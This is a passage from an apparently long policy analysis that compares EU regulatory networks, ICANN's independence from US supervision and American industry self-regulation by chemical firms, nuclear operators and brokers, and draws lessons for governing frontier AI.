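The regulators nearly lost in 2009, when the Czech government, which was chairing the talks between governments, proposed a larger EU agency in the hope that Parliament would give up the veto in return. Most governments supported the proposal, but enough objected to block it. Regulators told Boeger and Corkin that a few of them rewrote the text over a weekend, checked that Parliament would accept it, and passed it to their ministries to put forward.

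The result was the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications, or BEREC. The heads of the national regulators take its decisions by a two-thirds majority, and the Commission attends without a vote. If BEREC or the Commission objects to a remedy a national regulator proposes, the regulator must take "utmost account" of the objection but can go ahead if it gives reasons. The regulators also kept their informal group, where they can talk without the Commission.

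Boeger and Corkin argue that existing networks can slow or prevent centralisation, but they do not claim that one sector proves it. They could confirm the story of the weekend only with the regulators, who may have exaggerated their own part. Many governments opposed a new agency for their own reasons, so the Commission's plan might have failed anyway. Ofcom's break with its government is better evidence that regulators acted independently, but it does not show how much difference they made.

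In 2016 the Commission made another attempt to replace the network, proposing to turn BEREC into a full agency. The law that governments and Parliament passed in 2018 left the national regulators in charge. It extended the Commission's veto to a few kinds of remedy, but only where BEREC shares its doubts.

### Energy: an agency that regulators wanted

In 2007 ERGEG, the energy regulators' group, proposed that it become a European body with extensive powers, and the Commission's proposal that September largely followed its ideas, according to Thatcher and Coen. The EU adopted a version of the proposal in 2009, and the Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) began work in 2011.

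National regulators continued to supervise their own companies. ACER could make a binding decision about a cable or pipeline between two countries if the regulators on each side failed to agree within six months or asked it to decide. Its director needed the approval of a board of national regulators, and companies could appeal to a separate ACER board and then to the EU courts.

Energy regulators were more willing to accept an agency, probably because more of their decisions required agreement across borders. Portugal's regulator can set the price of renting a telephone line without consulting Poland's, but it has to agree with Spain's regulator on the terms for a power cable the two countries share.

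Levi-Faur (2011), in *Regulatory networks and regulatory agencification*, describes three ways agencies and networks combine. An agency may replace a network, create and control one, or draw its strength from networking (a "networked agency"). ACER fits the last description. The creation of an agency is therefore weak evidence that power has moved to the centre, and who votes on the agency's decisions is a more useful indicator.

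Thatcher and Coen found a similar pattern when they traced reforms in securities, telecoms and energy through documents, press reports and interviews. Each arrangement caused dissatisfaction and demands for a stronger one, but existing bodies shaped their successors. Reformers sometimes added a new body beside an old one (layering) and sometimes gave an old body new functions (conversion). Power became more centralised with each round, but the regulators usually kept a role. However, they finished the study in early 2008, before the financial crisis had tested the pattern.

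### Did national regulators follow the networks' rules?

Maggetti and Gilardi (2011), in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, examined whether voluntary standards changed national rules. They followed the 29 national members of the Committee of European Securities Regulators, one of the strongest and most transparent networks, from 2001 to 2010. They looked at three standards and a set of guidelines, on subjects such as what investment firms must tell their customers. The network's own review panel had scored each country on each item, giving one point if the country had made it compulsory, half a point for partial adoption and zero otherwise.

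Most countries had adopted much of the three standards, though often selectively or in part. Only Austria and Iceland had adopted none of them. The full adopters included Britain and Ireland, whose rules were already close to the standards, but also Greece and Cyprus, whose rules were not, so countries weren't just adopting what they already had.

For one standard, on enforcing financial reporting rules, Maggetti and Gilardi also measured how central each regulator was to the network by counting the boards and working groups it shared with others. More central regulators had adopted more of the standard by 2006, but most of the others caught up by 2010. The estimates imply that a country that had adopted none of the standard in 2006 would typically have adopted 70 percent of it by 2010, and one that had adopted half would have reached about 88 percent.

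Some of this catching up was inevitable, because a country that had already adopted everything could not improve. The link between centrality and speed also does not prove that participation caused adoption, because a regulator that already liked a standard might have joined more working groups. Maggetti and Gilardi expect adoption to be lower in weaker networks.

Their later comparison of four networks, *Network governance and the domestic adoption of soft rules* (2014), found that monitoring and public reporting increased the eventual level of adoption. Countries also adopted rules earlier in fields where they depended heavily on one another. This suggests that voluntary rules can work better than the White House commitments of 2023 did if somebody checks compliance and publishes the results.

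### Banking: two crises and a transfer of power

A national bank supervisor can adopt every common rule and still fail to notice that a bank is about to collapse. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors could write guidelines but could not overrule a national supervisor that missed or hid a problem. When banks failed in 2008, each government rescued its own banks with its own taxpayers' money, so national supervisors had good reason to put their own country's banks and budget first.

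In January 2011 the EU replaced the committee with the European Banking Authority. It could draft technical standards, which became binding once the Commission adopted them, and settle some disputes between supervisors. But national supervisors held the votes on its main board and continued to supervise the banks. Governments insisted that its decisions in disputes and emergencies not interfere with their fiscal responsibilities. A government that objected on those grounds could suspend a decision in a dispute. If the authority upheld the decision, the government could take the matter to the other governments.

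In July 2011 the authority published the results of a stress test, which estimates whether banks could survive a severe recession. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed but needed a government rescue within three months.

By then, bank rescues were also weakening governments' finances. Ireland had taken emergency loans from its European partners and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks, and Spain sought European help for its banks in June 2012. That month, euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into banks, but only once there was an effective single supervisor involving the ECB.

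The ECB began supervising banks in November 2014. It directly supervised about 120 of the largest banking groups and could withdraw a bank's licence. National authorities continued to supervise smaller banks day to day, but the ECB could take over supervision of any of them. A bank that disputed a decision could ask an ECB review board to look at it again, or go to the EU courts.

National supervisors still had a role. They sat on the ECB's supervisory board, and their staff joined the teams that examined the large banks. But the ECB could now give them instructions, which no one had been able to do in the old committee.

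Maggetti and Gilardi doubt that the EU created new financial agencies after 2008 mainly in response to failure. They suggest that the crisis gave it an opportunity to expand its authority through a fashionable type of institution. They point out that the securities network had never been responsible for preventing risks to the whole financial system. Their argument is reasonable for securities but less convincing for banking, where supervisors had missed serious problems and taxpayers had paid for them.

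### Competition: a network with a takeover clause

Competition policy moved power in the opposite direction, from the Commission to the member states. Companies used to notify the Commission of agreements that might restrict trade between member states, and only the Commission could exempt such agreements from the ban on anti-competitive ones. Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in May 2004, abolished this system and let national authorities and courts apply the EU's competition rules in full. The Commission and the national authorities coordinate through the European Competition Network.

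The Commission kept the power to take cases back from national authorities. Under Article 11(6) of the regulation, these authorities lose their power to apply EU competition law to a case once the Commission opens formal proceedings in it. If an authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first but does not need its consent. National authorities must also tell the Commission when they start an investigation, and again at least 30 days before they order a company to stop an infringement, which gives the Commission time to step in.

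The European Commission does not always use this power. In November 2020 it opened an investigation into how Amazon chose which sellers to feature on its websites, but left out Italy, where the national authority was already looking into similar conduct. The Italian authority fined Amazon more than €1.1 billion the following year.

*Network effects* (Vantaggiato, Kassim and Wright, 2020) describes European networks as a way to harmonise regulation while avoiding a politically unacceptable centralisation of powers. Article 11(6) helps the competition network do this. The Commission has too few staff to investigate every suspected cartel in Europe, so it needs the national authorities, which know that it can intervene if they protect a national company or apply the law oddly. This is an example of the shadow of hierarchy among public bodies, but the Commission's restraint in using the power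 does not show how much the power influences the national authorities, since they might cooperate just as well without it.

### Why banking centralised and telecoms did not

The table shows who held the four powers after these changes.

| Sector | Who set the rules | Who tested | Who could block | Who heard appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, from 2009 | EU lawmakers, with national regulators choosing remedies | National regulators | National regulators, with a limited Commission veto | National courts and tribunals |
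| Energy, from 2011 | EU lawmakers and the Commission, with advice from ACER | National regulators | National regulators, or ACER in some cross-border disputes | National courts, or ACER's appeal board and the EU courts |
| Large euro-area banks, from 2014 | EU lawmakers and the Commission, with drafts from the European Banking Authority | The ECB, with national staff | The ECB | An ECB review board and the EU courts |
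| Competition, from 2004 | EU lawmakers, the Commission and the courts | National authorities or the Commission | Whichever of them had the case, though the Commission could take it over | National or EU courts |

The power to block individual companies moved decisively to the centre only in banking. The most obvious reason is that a bank supervisor's bad mistake may force the government to find billions of euros over a weekend, while a telecoms regulator that sets a bad price makes telephone users pay too much and keeps rivals out. Once euro-area governments were preparing to pay for one another's banks, those with the money had a strong reason to stop trusting other countries' supervisors.

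A crisis alone does not seem to have been enough to move power over banks from national supervisors to the ECB. After 2008, when each government still paid for its own rescues, the EU created an authority that national supervisors controlled, and it protected national budgets from that authority's decisions. It moved power to the ECB only after the sovereign-debt crisis, when rescues became a shared expense. Britain and Sweden also went through the 2008 crisis, but they did not belong to the euro area's rescue fund, and their supervisors kept control of their banks. The comparison is imperfect because the later crisis came on top of the earlier one, and because countries outside the euro had no vote on the ECB's governing council. Still, it fits an explanation based on shared costs better than one based on crisis alone.

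The transfer was also legally easier because the EU treaties already allowed governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks by unanimous vote. A telecoms regulator with comparable powers would probably have needed a treaty change.

Resistance mattered in both sectors, but in banking it mostly limited the change rather than preventing it. Germany, for example, wanted to keep its many small savings banks under national supervision, and the final law left most banks with less than €30 billion in assets to national authorities. In telecoms, governments that disliked new EU agencies and regulators who wanted to keep their influence both resisted change, and no disaster weakened their case.

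### How far the comparison applies to AI

The members of these networks are public bodies, which limits what we can learn about AI from the networks' survival. Ofcom could already give orders to British telephone companies, so the argument over BEREC was about which public authority should have the final say. The Frontier Model Forum and METR have no such powers. If a government took control of frontier AI, it would move power from private organisations to the state, which did not happen in these four cases.

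The Florence Forum is a closer parallel because companies and consumer groups took part in it. The forum survived, but regulators built a separate network to do the work it did badly. Governments could similarly keep meeting with AI companies but move the difficult decisions to a body that excludes them.

AI companies would also find it harder to copy the telecoms regulators' campaign. Both groups have expertise that governments need, but the regulators were official advisers to their ministries. Boeger and Corkin suggest that broader coalitions of interested parties lack this insider status. A minister can more easily dismiss a company's advice about its own regulation as lobbying.

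The competition network gives more reason to think that a network could survive under a stronger state. A government could let outside evaluators and companies do most of the testing, while keeping the right to take over a case. But the Commission leaves cases to national authorities partly because it can't handle them all. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so a well-staffed government might take every important case itself. The EU has already made the Commission, through its AI Office, the central enforcer of its rules for general-purpose AI models.

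The banking example suggests that countries will demand a say over one another's AI companies if they expect to share the costs of a disaster, but they would need leverage to get it. The richer euro-area governments could refuse to pay for bank rescues until a common supervisor was in place, whereas a country that would suffer from another country's AI accident may have nothing comparable to withhold.

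## ICANN and the management of internet names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the names and numbers computers use to find one another. The US Commerce Department supervised it from 1998 until October 2016, when that role passed to the companies, engineers, internet users and governments that take part in ICANN's work. Governments rarely give up power in this way, and several have since tried to use ICANN for their own ends or to replace it.

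### The root of the naming system

A computer needs a number, called an IP address, to reach a website. If it has only a name, such as www.example.fr, it looks up the number in a series of directories. A root server supplies the location of the .fr directory, which supplies the location of example.fr's own server, which supplies the number. All the root servers publish copies of one file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain (an ending such as .fr, .com or .org) and the location of its directory.

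Deleting .fr from the root zone would leave French computers connected, but within about two days, as other computers' stored copies of the entry expired, people could no longer use names ending in .fr to reach websites or send email. Whoever controls the root zone therefore has a chokepoint of the kind Farrell and Newman describe. Mueller (2015), a public policy professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has studied ICANN and campaigned over it since its early years, counts the root zone among the internet's few central points of control.

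This control depends on trust. Internet providers choose which root servers to consult, and a dozen independent organisations, including universities and companies, run the servers. The providers and operators all use the same file because everyone else does. If the file's manager began removing countries for political reasons, others could publish a rival file.

### A private body under American supervision

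Until 1998 Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, looked after the lists under a US government contract. By then names had become valuable, and companies were fighting over trademarks and who could sell new domain endings. Mueller recalls in an interview, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025), that engineers were making policy about markets and trademarks without a mandate. The Clinton administration did not want to regulate names itself or hand them to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, where only governments vote. It invited the people who ran and used the internet to set up a non-profit instead.

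The Commerce Department recognised ICANN under an agreement in 1998 but kept final authority over changes to the root zone file. ICANN handled requests to change the file, and an American company, now called Verisign, edited it. Neither could make a change without approval from the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The department had planned to withdraw by September 2000 but did not do so until 2016.

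One reason was that few people trusted ICANN. The department had told it to create a membership to help elect the board, and in 2000 internet users elected several critics, including a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to Mueller, the other directors kept the critics out of decisions. The board then abolished the elections. In 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it, as Mueller recalled in a keynote published by his research group, the Internet Governance Project (2024).

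A dispute over pornography showed how the United States could use its position to press ICANN without giving an order. In 2004 a company called ICM Registry applied to run a new domain ending, .xxx, for adult websites, and in June 2005 ICANN's board voted to negotiate a contract. Two months later a senior Commerce Department official wrote to ICANN that the department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails of concern, and asked for more time. Other governments also objected, and in 2007 the board rejected the application. ICM appealed to an independent panel, which ruled two to one in 2010 that the board had not applied its own policy fairly. The panel regarded its ruling as advisory, but ICANN approved .xxx the following year over some governments' objections.

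Nobody can say how much the American letter influenced the board, because the board was hearing similar complaints from elsewhere. But only the American government could have kept .xxx out of the root after ICANN had approved it, and other governments resented that power.

### Why the United States let go

Governments had already challenged the arrangement at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in 2003 and 2005. Many argued that public policy for the internet belonged to states, and that no single state should supervise ICANN. During this dispute, ICANN's supporters began to call their model "multistakeholder", though Mueller points out that ICANN's founders had usually talked about privatisation. The American government refused to give up control of the root, and governments at the summit settled for the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting for discussing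 policy that has no power to make it.

Mueller thinks the United States eventually gave up its supervision of ICANN because its position was contradictory. At an ITU conference in December 2012, American diplomats opposed giving governments more power over the internet, while other delegations pointed out that the United States itself had special power over ICANN. Six months later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Supervising ICANN had not helped the National Security Agency spy on anyone, but Mueller thinks it was not entirely unfair for other countries to connect the two. Withdrawing would answer the complaint and make it easier to defend a private ICANN against the ITU.

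This explains the timing well, though Mueller took part in these events and strongly supported the outcome. It probably also helped that the power was hard to use. If an American president had deleted a hostile country's names, other countries would have had a strong reason to build their own root. The United States could therefore gain goodwill by giving up a power it could hardly use without losing it. A government is less likely to give up a power it can use routinely.

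### The conditions of the transfer

On 14 March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to convene a discussion of what should replace NTIA's role. The plan needed broad support and had to meet four conditions: strengthen the multi-stakeholder model, keep the naming system secure and stable, meet the needs of its customers and keep the internet open. NTIA also used its remaining control to rule out any plan that put a government-led or intergovernmental organisation in its place. CircleID (2014) reported that the head of the ITU nevertheless publicly welcomed the announcement.

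Removing NTIA would end the contract that had been the main outside check on ICANN's board, so the American government made stronger accountability a condition of the transfer. A working group from ICANN's communities spent more than a year designing the accountability measures. The group first wanted ICANN to have a legal member, because California law gives the members of a non-profit strong rights against its directors. The board resisted and proposed its own scheme. The Register's *ICANN* (2015) quotes one participant who accused the board of abusing its role by replacing a public process with its own preferences.

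The two sides compromised on a body called the Empowered Community. Its five groups represent the domain-name industry and its commercial and non-commercial users, the managers of country endings, the registries that distribute IP addresses, individual internet users, and governments. If enough of the groups agree, they can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws or remove directors. They can also dismiss the whole board, which normally requires four of the five to agree. Rulings by the independent panel became binding. Governments gained a vote in this body, but they cannot use it when the other groups challenge a board decision that followed the governments' advice.

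The shadow of hierarchy was unusually effective here. ICANN's board accepted limits on its power that it had resisted for years, because ICANN would not have gained its independence without them. But the threat of withholding independence disappeared once the transfer was complete, and the communities have had to enforce the new rules themselves.

Senator Ted Cruz opposed the plan, arguing that President Obama was handing the internet to Russia and China, and for two years Congress barred NTIA from spending money on the transfer. The administration replied that an independent ICANN would be harder for authoritarian governments to influence. Congress let the ban lapse, and on 30 September 2016 a federal judge in Texas refused a request from four states to stop the transfer. NTIA's contract with ICANN expired that night.

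### Pressure since 2016

The strongest pressure on ICANN after it became independent came from California. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. Charities and campaign groups worldwide use .org, which then had about 10.5 million names. The sale would have brought the Internet Society about $1 billion and turned the registry into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold.

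Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, supervised the state's non-profits, including ICANN. On 15 April 2020 he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval", and that he would take whatever action was necessary to protect the non-profit community. The next day ICANN and the registry moved the decision deadline from 20 April to 4 May. On 30 April the board refused consent. Its reasons in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) included the debt, the loss of non-profit status and the registry's failure to consult its users properly.

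Domain Name Wire, a trade publication, suggested that the board might have weighed fighting Ethos in court against fighting Becerra. Becerra's letter may have decided the matter, or it may have given the board an excuse to do what it already wanted. ICANN had received more than 30 letters about the sale, protesters had gathered outside its offices, and it had sent the registry a third round of questions before Becerra wrote. Even so, Becerra, who answered only to Californians, had legal power over ICANN that no foreign government had.

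Ukraine's request was more dramatic, but it put ICANN under less legal pressure. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked ICANN to have Russia's top-level domains revoked. Ukraine also asked it to arrange the withdrawal of the certificates that prove Russian websites are genuine and to shut down root servers in Russia, according to the reply from ICANN's then chief executive (Marby, 2022). ICANN did not control the certificates, and independent organisations ran most of the servers, but ICANN could have started the process of removing .ru from the root.

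Marby refused, replying that ICANN's policies did not let it act alone against a country's domain and that such requests had to come from the country concerned. *More than Names and Numbers?* (Lischewski, 2022) also quotes his warning that acting on one country's request about another would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system. RIPE NCC, which distributes IP addresses in Europe and the Middle East, refused a similar request. Experts Lischewski cites added that the measure would mainly have hurt ordinary Russians by leaving them with few sources of news besides state propaganda.

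ICANN's refusal of Ukraine's request to remove .ru is good evidence that it can stay neutral under moral pressure, but weaker evidence of its independence, because no government with legal authority over ICANN insisted that it comply. The 2016 transfer probably still helped. Under the old arrangement, NTIA would have had to approve the removal, so Ukraine could have taken its request to Washington, and Russia could have blamed the American government for the outcome.

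The ITU has not gained control of names either. During the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit, Russia again called for the UN and the ITU to have more authority, and again failed, according to Ermert in *Internet Governance*. The American delegation wanted the UN to stay out of internet governance altogether. Governments objected to two late drafts before the General Assembly adopted a final text without a vote on 17 December 2025. The text made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, but Afnic, which runs .fr, points out that the Forum still has no formal power to make decisions.

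ICANN's supporters can fairly call this a success, but it is partly the result of deadlock. Governments that want the UN to run the internet and governments that want the UN to stay out of it can both block a change, and ICANN benefits when they do. The review therefore does not show that most governments are content with ICANN.

### Who holds the power now

The table covers endings such as .com and .org. Each country largely decides how to run its own.

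| Power | Before October 2016 | Since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | ICANN's board, mostly on proposals from its communities | The same, but the communities can block changes to the bylaws |
| Who tests | ICANN's staff, with NTIA checking each change to the root | ICANN's staff |
| Who can block | ICANN's board, and NTIA for any change to the root | ICANN's board, whose members the communities can remove |
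| Who hears appeals | An independent panel with advisory rulings, and American courts | An independent panel with binding rulings, and American courts |

The transfer mainly removed NTIA's power to check and block changes. The United States kept its other legal powers over the naming system, because ICANN is still a Californian corporation subject to American courts and sanctions. In 2016, shortly before the transfer, a federal appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism seize Iran's .ir domain to collect damages that Iran owed them. Although the ruling favored Iran, American judges had the power to decide the matter. The Commerce Department also still has an agreement with Verisign that limits the price of .com names.

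Other critics worry more about the influence of companies. Registries and the firms that sell names provide most of ICANN's income, and they can pay people to attend its meetings. Mueller, who defends the model, concedes that participation takes time and money, so specialists and businesses do most of it. CircleID's *ICANN Is Broken* criticizes the board for suspending a regular review of its accountability, and argues that ICANN risks becoming a "glorified trade association". The complaint matters because the United States can no longer threaten to withhold independence from ICANN if it neglects these reviews.

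Governments are also regulating parts of the system from outside. Mueller described an American plan to make ICANN's root operations and other internet bodies report cyber-attacks to a federal agency. ICANN asked for an exemption, and he understood that officials were receptive. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity law covers companies that run and sell domain names, but legislators removed the root servers from the final text.

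### What it costs a state to leave

A government that dislikes ICANN can publish its own root zone. An exact copy causes few problems, and Russia has built a national naming system as a backup. Problems begin when the copies differ. If Russia gave .com to a Russian company, a Russian who typed the address of a foreign shop could reach the wrong website or none at all. If it created its own new domain endings, foreign customers could not reach the businesses that used them.

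A government that broke away from the shared root would also gain little, because it already has authority over its own country's domain ending and can order local internet providers to block websites, as China does. Nearly all governments do better with one root than with several, even if they disagree about who should manage it.

AI developers share no system that would be as damaging to leave as the domain name system. If France and Kenya set different safety rules for AI models, models will still work in both countries. A government can ignore the Frontier Model Forum without losing access to anything its citizens use. Mueller himself finds calls for global governance of AI laughable, partly because AI has "no centralized root zone" that would give everyone an interest in cooperating. He adds that domain names were a new resource and almost no government had authority over them yet, whereas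 governments already have authority over the companies that build AI.

He still thinks other sectors can learn from ICANN. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* describes his hope that industry self-regulation or new transnational bodies could manage some AI risks, because states tend to turn technologies into weapons or surveillance tools. That may justify wanting such a body, but it does not give governments a reason to obey it.

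Control over advanced chips strengthens governments rather than networks of developers. The technical standards that let AI models work with other software are more like the internet's naming system, since a company that abandons a popular standard loses connections to other software. But those standards do not determine whether a model is safe to release. Governments could discourage withdrawal by agreeing to admit any model that passed a shared test, since companies from a country that withdrew would lose easy access to the other markets. That arrangement would depend on laws that the same governments could repeal, whereas ICANN can rely on two conflicting address books being worse than one.

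## American self-regulation among auditors, nuclear operators, chemical firms and brokers

American industries have often responded to a scandal or the threat of a law by regulating themselves. Brokers did so in the 1930s, auditors in 1977, nuclear operators in 1979 and chemical companies in 1989. These industries' private bodies had to get companies to do things that cost them money, unlike ICANN, which manages a system that everyone wants to share. The chemical programme probably did not cut pollution. The nuclear operators' institute still inspects American reactors and has a good reputation. The brokers' association became a powerful regulator under government supervision. Congress replaced the auditors' system with a new board in 2002.

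### Chemical firms: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans blamed the whole chemical industry. The share with a favourable view of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

Trade associations have little reason to impose strict rules, because companies can get many of the benefits of the associations' lobbying without joining. Jennifer Nash found that associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered dangerous or untrustworthy. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required every member to follow it.

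The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had expelled none by the time of the study. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, since it often prevents competitors from punishing one another for breaking a collective agreement.

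King and Lenox tested whether such a code could work anyway. Members might shame the worst polluters at meetings or teach them better methods, but bad companies might also join to look respectable and then do less. They used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a facility of its size, in its part of the industry, in that year.

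Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The difference in pace was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. Compared with the years before 1990, however, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in reductions.

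This does not prove that membership made companies worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that companies may have joined because they were already struggling to cut pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

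They tried to remove this bias by looking at pressures on a company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow may be more likely to join Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. Using this method on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution per employee. In several of their estimates, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable plants.

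Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Companies may have needed less policing to follow the safety advice because an explosion can wreck their own plants, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

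The association later introduced outside checks. Terry Yosie, who defended the programme in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said it had a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to be certified. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. Certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a suitable management system, and a company with one can still pollute heavily.

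Responsible Care may still have given companies what they wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after Bhopal, and less after the programme began. Investors had some reason to worry less if accidents were becoming rarer. But a code that protects an industry's reputation also weakens the pressure that led the industry to adopt it, whether or not members pollute less.

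### Nuclear operators: inspection with a regulator behind it

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public and lowered share prices across the electricity industry. That December nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman later said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", a remark Barnett and King quote from Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The operators also had a legal reason to worry about one another, because the Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers.

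INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors work at other plants, so they know good practice and where people cut corners. The team watches the staff at work, reports to the company's chief executive and gives the plant a score. At an annual meeting the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor score embarrasses executives in front of the peers whose opinion they probably value most.

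A poor score also costs an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer takes INPO's scores into account when it sets premiums. The same insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. INPO cannot fine anyone or close a reactor, but these insurance terms give it a penalty that the chemical association lacked.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can do both. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. This backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner INPO had pressed for years to run the plant better, without much success. In 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then blamed the company's senior management. Its pressure worked much better now that the reactor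 was earning nothing, and the company's two top executives left early the next year.

The NRC in turn relied on INPO. When Congress told it in 1982 to set training requirements for plant workers, the NRC used INPO's accreditation scheme instead of writing binding rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough. The NRC issued a rule in 1993 but still accepts INPO accreditation as compliance. A binding rule can therefore coexist with a functioning industry network, at least where the regulator trusts the network's work.

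Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the NRC also tightened its regulation after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Nearly every operator joined INPO at the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for chemical firms. Both INPO and the NRC missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

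Outsiders also have trouble judging INPO because it keeps its plant evaluations confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it means the public must trust the industry's account of its own inspections.

Rees listed conditions that other industries may lack. There were few nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company lost little by teaching its methods to another. The industry also had the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

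### Brokers: a private body with public powers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), created in 1934 after the Wall Street crash, could not easily police thousands of small brokers who traded shares outside the stock exchanges, so Congress passed the Maloney Act of 1938. The act let these brokers form associations that would write and enforce rules under SEC supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role in self-regulation to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

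Only one general association of brokers registered, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body people have in mind when they propose a "FINRA for AI". FINRA is a private non-profit funded by member fees and fines, with no taxpayer money. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board.

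FINRA writes rules, which usually need SEC approval, and examines brokers' books. It can fine firms, ban individuals and expel members. Since 1983 nearly all brokers who deal with the public have had to belong, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. A broker can appeal to a FINRA panel, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

This structure survived a scandal at the brokers' association itself. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted certain prices for leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and their profits high. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the association, which ran Nasdaq, had been too close to the dealers to police them properly. It censured the association and made it spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement. The association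 also separated its regulatory work from its operation of the market. The SEC already had the power to order changes, so Congress did not need to create a new regulator.

FINRA's control over who can work as a broker has created a constitutional problem. In 2022 it sanctioned Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, for breaking its rules, as National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) recounts. It then accused Alpine of disobeying the resulting order and started a fast-track case to expel it. Alpine asked a court to intervene. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), Alpine argued that if FINRA was private, the government had delegated too much authority to it, and that if FINRA was part of the government, its fast-track proceedings violated the Constitution's rules on appointing officials.

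The trial judge held that FINRA was private and that its powers were lawful because the SEC could review all its decisions. On 22 November 2024 an appeals court disagreed, by two votes to one, about the timing of that review, because an expelled broker might go out of business before the SEC had looked at its case. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or Alpine had let the deadline for requesting a review pass (Stradley Ronon, *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, 2024).

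The ruling was preliminary and narrow. FINRA could continue its fast-track hearing, and the judges left Alpine's main constitutional challenges unresolved, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024). FINRA told reporters it could adapt, and one lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Finra Likely to Amend Expulsion Practices in Wake of Ruling* thought FINRA had "dodged a bullet". Still, the court's reasoning suggests that the more damage a private regulator can do to a company, the sooner a public official must be able to check its decision.

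### Auditors: from peer review to a public board

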